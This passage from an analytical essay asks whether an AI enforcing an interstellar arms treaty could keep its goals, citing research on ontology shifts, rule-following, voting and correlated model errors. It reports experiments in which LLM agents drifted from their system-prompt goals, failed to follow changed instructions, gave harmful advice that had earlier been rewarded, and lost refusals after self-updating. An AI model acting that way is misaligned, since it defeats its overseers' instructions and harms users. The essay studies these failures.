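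In his worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. Its utility function assigns values to the four squares of the old model, so strictly speaking it has no values for the squares of the new one.

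De Blanc's solution is to look for a translation from the new model to the old one and another translation back. Good translations let each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a position into the old model, predicts the result of a move there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. A program starts with random translations and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch. After ten runs, the best translation from new to old was this:

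| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gave a value of 1 to square 4 and 0 to the others, so the translated goal gives 1 to the new square 5. The agent goes to the right-hand end, as expected.

The method works less well for a boundary. Suppose A and B divide a row of four stars, with the first two for A and the last two for B. A better telescope then shows five stars. By the same translation, the middle star is 50.3% in A's half and 49.6% in B's. If B puts a gun there, it is unclear how the clause applies. The corridor is symmetrical, so the slight excess on A's side presumably comes from the program's search. An enforcer that followed the larger number would award A the star by accident, and another run might award it to B.

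De Blanc shows that a goal defined in one model has no automatic meaning in its successor, so an agent that changes models needs a rule for translating the goal. He does not show that the translation must go wrong, and in his own example it goes right. His method, which he describes as ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which remain the same when the model changes, but he rejects this because the agent could then manipulate its inputs. For example, an enforcer whose goal was to see no weapons could achieve it by covering its telescopes.

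Some concepts may survive a change of model without any special arrangement. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two agents who make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different internal concepts. One agent can be sure of recovering its concept from the other's model if the concept passes two tests:

- Anyone who knows the concept's value learns nothing more about one part of the world from looking at another part.
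- Each part on its own is enough to work out that value.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium passes both tests. It is the same in every region, and once an observer knows it, the exact state of the molecules in one region gives no further information about those in another. So de Blanc's temperature example may be less of a crisis than it looks, because a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the gas must contain enough information to recover its temperature.

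"Weapon" looks much less promising. No one can tell from a lens or a battery alone whether the machine around it is a weapon, and the answer may depend on who controls the machine and where it is. The theorem also requires the old and new models to agree about the observations in question, but an enforcer usually adopts new physics because the old predictions failed somewhere. Even when a concept can be recovered, there is no guarantee that the enforcer will keep using it.

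### One record, many rules

An enforcer that never changes its physics faces a related problem, because its past rulings do not settle its future ones. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the general form of this problem famous in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his example. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic then claims that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's earlier sums fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer.

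Saying that the person learned a general rule doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret the words of the rule as well. Pointing to the person's disposition to give sums doesn't help much either, because a human being can only handle numbers up to some size, and infinitely many functions agree with addition up to that size and differ beyond it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses, the sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, so the doubt isn't about mistakes. An enforcer with perfect error-correcting codes is in much the same position.

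Suppose that every device the enforcer has judged so far had a power below one gigawatt. Under rule A, a weapon is anything that can wreck a ship from a distance. Rule B is the same, except that nothing above a gigawatt counts. All the past rulings fit both rules, which give different answers only when someone builds a two-gigawatt machine that can wreck a ship from a distance.

This does not mean that the enforcer will switch from one rule to the other. A computer with an ordinary addition program will print 125 today and in a million years. Kripke's problem concerns what makes an answer correct, not how often a machine's answers change. He called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". The solution he attributes to Wittgenstein relies on a community, whose members accept that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often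 enough. This offers little reassurance for a treaty meant to last a billion years, because the people who shared A's and B's use of "weapon" will be gone for nearly all of that time. If the enforcer becomes the main user of the word, there may be nobody left who can correct it.

Kripke also applied the argument to machines. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) explains that any physical machine can break down, but people can identify a breakdown only if they already know which function the machine is supposed to compute. Otherwise, the machine might be working normally and computing a different function. If every copy of the enforcer clears the city-burning mirror, nobody can tell from the circuits alone whether that is a defect or the rule A and B asked for. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function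 can avoid his criticisms without circularity. In practice, A and B can avoid the problem in arithmetic by writing down the function they want, but for "weapon" they have only examples and explanations.

The problem is a practical one for systems that learn from examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested language models on addition. The models were nearly always right on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none eliminated the collapse. The cause may be partly technical, since other researchers have found that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a model represents each digit's position. Still, good results on familiar cases were weak evidence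 that the models had learned the rule.

An enforcer with this kind of flaw would have had the wrong rule in its interpreter from the first day, and the first two-gigawatt machine would expose it. From outside, A and B could easily mistake this for drift, since a system that had been right for a million years would suddenly be wrong.

### A mining laser in B's half

A changed ruling is not always a sign that something has gone wrong, either. Suppose that A brings a ten-megawatt mining laser into B's half to cut up asteroids. The beam has a wavelength of one micrometre and leaves through a mirror ten centimetres wide. At a distance L, a beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D spreads to a spot about

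2.44 × λ × L / D

across. At 1,000 kilometres, this laser makes a spot 24 metres wide, with about 16 times the intensity of sunlight near the Earth. A passing ship could cope with that, so the enforcer rules that the laser is not a weapon.

A year later, A fits the laser with a ten-metre mirror. The spot shrinks to 24 centimetres, and the beam is ten thousand times as intense, which is enough to melt steel. The enforcer now rules that the laser is a weapon. The facts have changed but the meaning of "weapon" has not, so the enforcer's goal has not drifted. The same is true if A leaves the laser alone but B moves its people into habitats with walls so thin that even the weaker beam could pierce them.

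Now suppose that neither the laser nor B's habitats change. The enforcer first sees the laser with its large mirror and classifies it as a weapon. Over the next million years, it deals with thousands of more powerful mining tools and gradually starts to classify beams like this one as ordinary equipment. When it reviews the case, it clears the laser. This is semantic drift, even though the enforcer has only learned true things about mining.

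Let m be the mandate, f the facts of a case, and I₀(m, f) the ruling that the original interpreter would give. After a long period of learning, the enforcer has a different interpreter, I₁. If its ruling changes because f has changed, and I₀ would have changed its ruling too, the enforcer is applying the mandate correctly. If I₁(m, f) differs from I₀(m, f) on the same facts, the enforcer has probably drifted. But it may have corrected an early mistake, such as a wrong figure for how far the beam spreads, so I₁'s ruling should be compared with what the original interpreter would conclude once it understood the facts.

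That condition brings back the problem with the stored mind, which has to learn before it can understand. *AGI and Lock-in* says that whether a change counts as drift or as an appropriate reaction to new information depends on the goal. It proposes some practical tests, but they work only if the original interpreter would have had a definite answer. Perhaps, when A and B signed, every machine that could wreck a ship from 1,000 kilometres away had been built for that purpose. Then, as with the two readings of "half", they would never have had to choose between a thing that *can* destroy ships and a thing that is *intended* to destroy them. A's laser with its large mirror can destroy ships but, if A is honest, isn't intended to. Two faithful copies of the original interpreter could therefore disagree about the laser without either having drifted.

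## Goal drift measured in current AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, when these models run as agents that take many actions in a row. An agent's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed while it works, but its context changes. The context is the text the agent reads before each action, which holds its instructions, the messages it has received and a record of what it has done. If the agent's behaviour changes during a run while its parameters stay fixed, the cause must be the context or the randomness in how it picks words. The experiments are therefore a small, direct test of whether correct processing of new information can shift a goal.

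### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) gave the agent one goal, either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio or to maximise profit. The stocks fell into two groups, so investing for one goal left less money for the other. Each step was a trading quarter in which the agent read the latest prices, then bought and sold. It also received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal, such as investors' complaints about poor returns, but none of these messages told it to change its goal.

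The main drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs with different random seeds.

All four models drifted over 30 quarters. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest, with scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, nearly eliminated the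 drift. A and B could apply this result when drafting their clause, which doesn't state that it overrides everything else.

The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train assistants to show. An email about how the agent could help pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand. So some of the drift probably comes from training these models to be accommodating, and A and B would have no reason to train an enforcer that way.

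In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then go back to cutting emissions. The treaty could produce a similar case. If a comet were heading for B's capital, A and B might tell the enforcer to let A station guns in B's half until the danger had passed, and then to enforce the clause again.

The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted in the ten quarters after it. They drifted more through inaction than action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put its new money into the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones it already owned. An enforcer with the same weakness would block new guns after the comet had passed but leave the old ones in place.

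Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the others. It went back to cutting emissions even after pursuing profit for 64 quarters, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context. The next ten quarters brought the total to more than 100,000. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell the wrong stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, without any pressure. The 240 runs without drift in purchases do not rule out rare failures, since a model that failed in 1% of runs would have a 9% chance of passing them all.

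To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern in their own record, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

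If the explanation is right, nobody can turn these scores into the yearly failure rate that the survival formula needs. Drift depended on what the record contained, and its length alone made little difference. An enforcer might go a million uneventful years without drifting and then drift during a decade of unusual cases, and 30 simulated quarters can't show how often such decades would occur.

### Drift taken over from a weaker agent

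Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with GPT-4o-mini and seven newer models or variants, using ten random seeds for each experiment. The "thinking" variants write out their reasoning before they act. With S for the money in the right stocks, M for the money in the wrong ones and T for the total budget, the drift score was

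0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T.

The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. It measures the agent's current holdings, so an agent that corrects itself can return to 0. Arike's score accumulates over the run, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

Under 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations. The system prompt was more explicit than Arike's, which may have helped. But GPT-4o-mini drifted despite that prompt, so the newer models are more resistant.

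Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had them continue it for ten more. The system prompt still demanded profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, generally moved further away from that goal. The thinking variants of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it.

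A second takeover used a GPT-4o-mini run with a 32-quarter temporary phase. The table also includes a test in which the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a model's own run.

| Model | Resists direct pressure | Reliably recovers from the pressured record | Reliably recovers from the 32-quarter record | Adopts a new goal in its own run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
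| GPT-5-mini | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | no | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | yes | no | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | no | no | no |

An enforcer that lasts a million years would hand over to a successor many times. Suppose the interpreter that allowed the ten thousand mirrors hands over to a better model, which has an intact copy of the clause and begins by reading the old rulings. If the new model behaves like most of the models in the table, it may keep allowing stronger mirrors, even though it would have banned them without reading those rulings.

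After 15 quarters of pursuing profit, the standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch to minimising emissions when the system prompt was changed to require it (last column). If A and B lawfully amended their clause, an enforcer like this might keep applying the old one because it had done so for so long.

Some of these results could have more innocent explanations. An agent might reasonably take 30 quarters of green investment as evidence of what its employer wants. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so its earlier failure may have been a misunderstanding. Both studies measure behaviour, and neither establishes whether anything like a goal inside the model has changed. For A and B, though, a weapon left in the wrong half is dangerous whether the enforcing AI's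 goals have changed or it has misunderstood its instructions.

The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents ordered an emergency-room queue with instructions to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well from GPT-4o-mini's record in this task, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after the record made under pressure. This test used only five seeds. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio, so the result offers little reassurance about an AI enforcing a treaty between star systems.

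A and B also can't identify a drift-resistant enforcer just by checking whether it refuses improper orders. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it was among the models most prone to inheriting drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had resisted 30 quarters of indirect pressure.

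### Texts rewritten in a chain

An enforcer can preserve its original clause with error-correcting codes, so it doesn't have to rewrite it. But over a million years it would probably have to condense its case records and translate them for newer systems, and its interpreter would rely on the results. Several experiments have tested what happens when a model rewrites a text and then repeatedly rewrites its own output. The computer copies each version exactly, so any change in meaning comes from the rewriting.

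Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing £50,000 car. In the version after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

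When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated news reports, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round went through four languages and used two models, only about 5% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds. Stricter instructions reduced the loss of accuracy, as did lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. With the temperature almost at zero, accuracy in a French chain dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

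A chain can also pull different texts towards the same result. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through 50 rewritings with each of six models and measured their toxicity (rude or abusive language), positivity, difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

value after 50 rewritings = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the value closer to I / (1 − s), wherever it started. For example, if I is 2 and s is 0.8, the limit is 10. A text with a difficulty of 20 comes out at 18 after one chain, 16.4 after two and about 11 after ten. Perez and colleagues found a limit of this kind for every model, task and property. The pull toward the limit was weakest when the instructions asked only for a rephrasing and strongest when they asked the model to continue the text. Toxicity quickly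 fell to almost nothing.

These are properties of style, so they don't directly show that the meaning changed. But if an enforcer's summaries are even slightly biased towards mild wording, a severe ruling and a lenient one could eventually read much the same.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, each time starting from the previous version. When a model always picked the likeliest next word, the sentence usually fell into a short loop. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Another changed the sentence to "The story commences with a prologue" and never brought back the "we". When the models picked words with some randomness, new sentences kept appearing for much longer. An enforcing AI whose summaries settled into a loop would eventually stop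 drifting, but it could preserve an early mistake for as long as it ran.

These experiments mostly used small or older models, but the strongest models of early 2026 still damaged documents in a harder test. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. Each edit took place in a fresh session. After 20 edits, the average similarity to the original was 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72% for GPT 5.4. After 100 edits, GPT 5.4 was below 60%, though the losses had slowed.

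Progress has been rapid. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 15% after 20 edits. Most models handled Python code without loss, and GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about a thousand tokens. Models would presumably preserve a ten-word clause better still, but a million years of case records would be much longer than these documents.

Many rounds were nearly perfect, and about 80% of the damage came from rare rounds in which the score dropped by ten points or more. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such drop. The leading models also tended to corrupt content where weaker ones deleted it, and a wrong entry is harder to notice than a missing one. A and B could therefore check a long series of perfect copies and still lose an important ruling in the next one.

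They could also check the wrong thing. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), an unchanged model rephrased medical notes five times. After each round, the researchers trained other programs to use the notes for two tasks. The programs predicted hospital readmission about as well as before, but they became steadily less accurate at assigning diagnosis codes, which requires finer details. The enforcer's archive might still show that A's mining laser had led to a dispute, but no longer record the width of the mirror that made it a weapon.

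### Agents that update themselves

A long-lived enforcer would probably do more than pass on records. It might keep notes on what had worked, write its own tools or continue its training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and found that agents could lose safe behaviour even when nobody was attacking them.

In one experiment, only the agent's memory changed, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4% with its notes in the context. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

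Another experiment tested for a failure like that of the enforcer that learned to avoid accusations because quiet warnings never led to a crisis. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and an agent with such a history responded with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had worked before, against the interests of the user or others, in more than 60% of cases. The researchers had designed the histories to encourage this behavior, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. They report similar results when the histories came from simulated conversations.

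Memory systems can strengthen this tendency through what they choose to keep. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of agents that save highly rated interactions and retrieve the ones most similar to a new case. An enforcer with such a memory would mainly consult rulings that A and B had liked. Repeated summarising could add to the problem. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, but does not measure, how a user's mild preference can become stronger each time an agent rewrites its notes. A note that B would rather not be inspected on holidays could become a rule against inspecting B at all.

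Shao and colleagues also report that agents created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. An enforcer with the right goal could still act wrongly because of a faulty program it wrote centuries earlier.

Safety also declined when the models' parameters changed. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. The decline was gradual in the two models they tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training. Another agent, which operated a computer and practised on tasks it had failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

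Training could also cause semantic drift. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes three ways this could happen when a written list of criteria guides training. The model's answers may become unlike those the criteria were written for, the model may learn to follow the wording of the criteria but not their intent, or the system that judges the answers may change. The survey proposes tracking how consistently a system applies the criteria throughout training, but leaves experimental confirmation to future work.

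The self-training experiments do not show that every learning system must lose its original restraints. Two of the methods trained models on coding and planning tasks, which gave the models little practice in refusing harmful requests. A and B could include treaty cases in every round of their enforcer's training, but someone would have to supply the right answers, including for machines that did not exist when A and B signed the treaty.

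## Many copies that vote on decisions

The agents in these experiments mostly worked alone, so nobody outvoted a bad judgement. An enforcer could instead put each case to several copies of its interpreter and act on the majority's ruling. This resembles repairing stored bits by majority vote, but rulings differ from bits in ways that limit what voting can do.

### Votes on bits and votes on judgements

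When five copies of a bit disagree, the majority almost always matches what A and B wrote. But nobody wrote down the right ruling on a machine that did not exist when A and B signed, so a majority of judges is only evidence of what the clause requires. The strength of that evidence depends on how the judges err. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes a similar distinction between hardware parts that wear out, which tend to fail independently, and mistakes in software design, which do not necessarily occur independently.

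Suppose that each judge errs in 10% of cases, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if at least two judges are wrong, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With eleven judges, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.03%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If judges vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding enough judges makes the chance of a wrong majority as small as desired.

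Now suppose that 1% of cases mislead every judge, perhaps because B disguises its warships so well that no judge can distinguish them from freighters through any telescope. Each judge still errs in 10% of all cases, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Judges | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 1% of cases mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
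| 5 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.02% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

Adding judges never brings the error rate in the last column below 1%. If the enforcer decides one hard case a year, eleven fully independent judges make about 300 wrong rulings in a million years, and twenty-one make about one. With the disguised warships, the enforcer makes about 10,000 wrong rulings whether it has eleven judges or twenty-one.

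Like stored bits, the voters need regular repair. Suppose that each of eleven copies has a one-in-a-million chance per year of drifting permanently from its original goals, and that a drifted copy always votes wrongly. After 100,000 years, the chance that most of them have drifted is 0.02%, against 9.5% for a single copy. After a million years it is 82%, against 63% for a single copy, because each copy is by then more likely than not to have drifted, and majority voting amplifies the likelier outcome. If the enforcer found every drifted copy and replaced it with a fresh original once a century, the chance of losing the majority at any time in a billion years would be below one in a hundred trillion. But the enforcer can detect a drifted copy only when a case comes up on which that copy dissents.

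Unlike bits, judgements also depend on one another. Suppose three judges must decide whether an object is a weapon and whether it is in B's half, and from those answers, whether A has broken the treaty.

| | Is it a weapon? | Is it in B's half? | Has A broken the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

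Every judge is consistent, but the majority holds that A has a weapon in B's half and yet has not broken the treaty. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A and B would have to agree in advance whether the judges vote on each question or only on the final ruling, since that choice can decide the case.

### Agreement among voters that may lie

The judges also have to learn how the others voted, and a faulty judge may tell different colleagues different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this problem as one of generals camped around a city, who communicate by messenger and some of whom are traitors. When a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, a solution has to meet two conditions:

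1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

In the treaty, the commander is whichever inspection station reports a sighting, and the lieutenants are the stations that receive the report.

Three stations cannot reliably agree if one of them lies. Suppose station 2 hears "gun" from station 1, but station 3 claims that station 1 told it "clear". If station 3 is lying, station 1 is honest and station 2 must act on "gun". But station 1 may instead be lying and have sent each of them a different report. Station 2 sees the same messages either way, so it has to act on "gun" in both cases. By the same reasoning, station 3 must act on the "clear" it heard directly. The two honest stations therefore do opposite things if station 1 is the liar.

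A fourth station solves the problem. Each of the three receivers tells the other two what it heard, then takes the majority of the three reports. If one receiver lies, the two honest reports outvote it. If the original reporter lies, all three receivers still get the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. Suppose 3f stations were enough. Then three stations could each simulate f of them, and one liar among the three would control only f simulated stations, which the scheme could tolerate. So three stations could cope with one liar, which is impossible.

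Lamport and colleagues' procedure for larger groups relays each report over f + 1 rounds, where f is the number of possible liars. A single report takes nine messages with four stations and one possible liar, and 3,609 with ten stations and three possible liars.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If a reporter signs both "gun" and "clear", the two messages prove that it lied, and the honest stations can agree no matter how many of the others lie. A and B would then have to trust the signature scheme for as long as the treaty lasts.

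The 3f + 1 rule also matters when deciding who builds the stations. If A builds half of them and can secretly control the ones it built, it controls far more than the one-third limit. Suppose instead that there are 13 stations, of which A builds four, B builds four, and the two build five together. The other nine can still agree if A corrupts its four, but the guarantee fails if B corrupts its four as well.

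The agreed report can still be false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that their procedure guarantees only that all the processors use the same value. If B blinds the telescope at station 1, every honest station will agree that the sky is clear. Several independent telescopes would help prevent this.

They would not help with drift, because "loyal" here means only that a station follows the procedure. A station that has come to classify mirrors capable of burning cities as freight equipment still counts as loyal, because it relays every message faithfully and votes according to its own judgment.

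Lamport and colleagues also argue that a few traitors can change the majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for enforcing a treaty. Suppose five of nine honest stations correctly identify a gun and four do not. Two lying stations can then produce a false six-to-five vote that there is no gun.

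### Voting between stars

If stations are ten light years apart, each round of messages takes ten years, so the four-station procedure takes 20 years for one report and the ten-station procedure takes 40. In 20 years, a gun platform moving at 1% of the speed of light covers 0.2 light years, about 400 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

The procedure without signatures also assumes that a station can tell when a message is missing, which it can do only after the longest possible travel time has passed. It then needs a default, just as the generals retreat if they receive no order. A faulty station can exploit either default by staying silent, hiding a gun if A and B take silence to mean "no weapon" or starting an attack if they take it to mean "weapon".

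So each star system needs its own panel for urgent cases, with members close enough to confer within minutes or hours. Distant panels can only review its rulings afterwards. Over long periods, the local panels may come to interpret the clause differently, even if the voting within each one works perfectly.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes centralising the interpretation of values as far as signal delays allow, partly because regions that each keep their own version might diverge and come into conflict. Several central interpreters could settle their disagreements before anyone else used a ruling, so that the failure of one would not be fatal. For civilisations too far apart to communicate, the paper suggests a perfectly preserved algorithm, fixed in advance, to settle any differences if they meet. This would work well for differences the two civilisations could foresee, but for others they would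 first have to agree on how the algorithm applies.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether separately made judges err independently is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, a task close to what an enforcer would do. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of an extra, thoroughly tested version.

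The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But the failures clustered.

| Versions failing on the same test | Tests expected if failures were independent | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| three or more | fewer than one | 704 |

On two tests, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one version. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Shared teaching does not seem to explain the shared faults, since the preliminary analysis found each of them at both universities.

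Supporters of voting criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the pair complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The 1986 paper had claimed only that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. By the paper's figures, a majority of all 27 versions would have been right on every test, because no more than eight ever failed together. With only three versions, two failing together would be enough to prevent a correct majority.

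Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how programs written independently can fail together. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. Two programmers who never meet fail independently on any given input, so both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

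(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

Only the first term would remain if all inputs were equally hard. Any variation in difficulty adds to this term, even if the programmers work independently on the same problem.

Suppose that 90% of treaty cases are easy, with each judge erring 5% of the time, and 10% are hard, with each judge erring 55% of the time. A single judge still errs in 10% of cases overall, as before. But a majority of three now errs in 6.4% of cases instead of 2.8%, and a majority of eleven in 6.3%. With 101 judges the error rate rises to about 8.4%, and with more judges it approaches 10%. A very large panel gets nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so it does hardly better than one judge. For A and B, the hard cases are likely to be the new machines, where semantic drift would begin.

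In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models made this mistake.

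Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But 5% of single programs failed 429 times or more, and 5% of groups failed 419 times. Voting removed one program's unusual errors but almost none of the failures caused by the shared mistake.

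### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models show the same pattern on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a problem for A and B, who would want the most capable judges they could get.

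Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

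An answer counted as correct in this test if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous verdict can even be less trustworthy than a split one. In the earlier example, where 1% of cases mislead every judge, about 3% of unanimous verdicts by eleven judges are wrong. Ten-to-one verdicts are almost never wrong, because the dissent shows that the case isn't one that misleads everyone.

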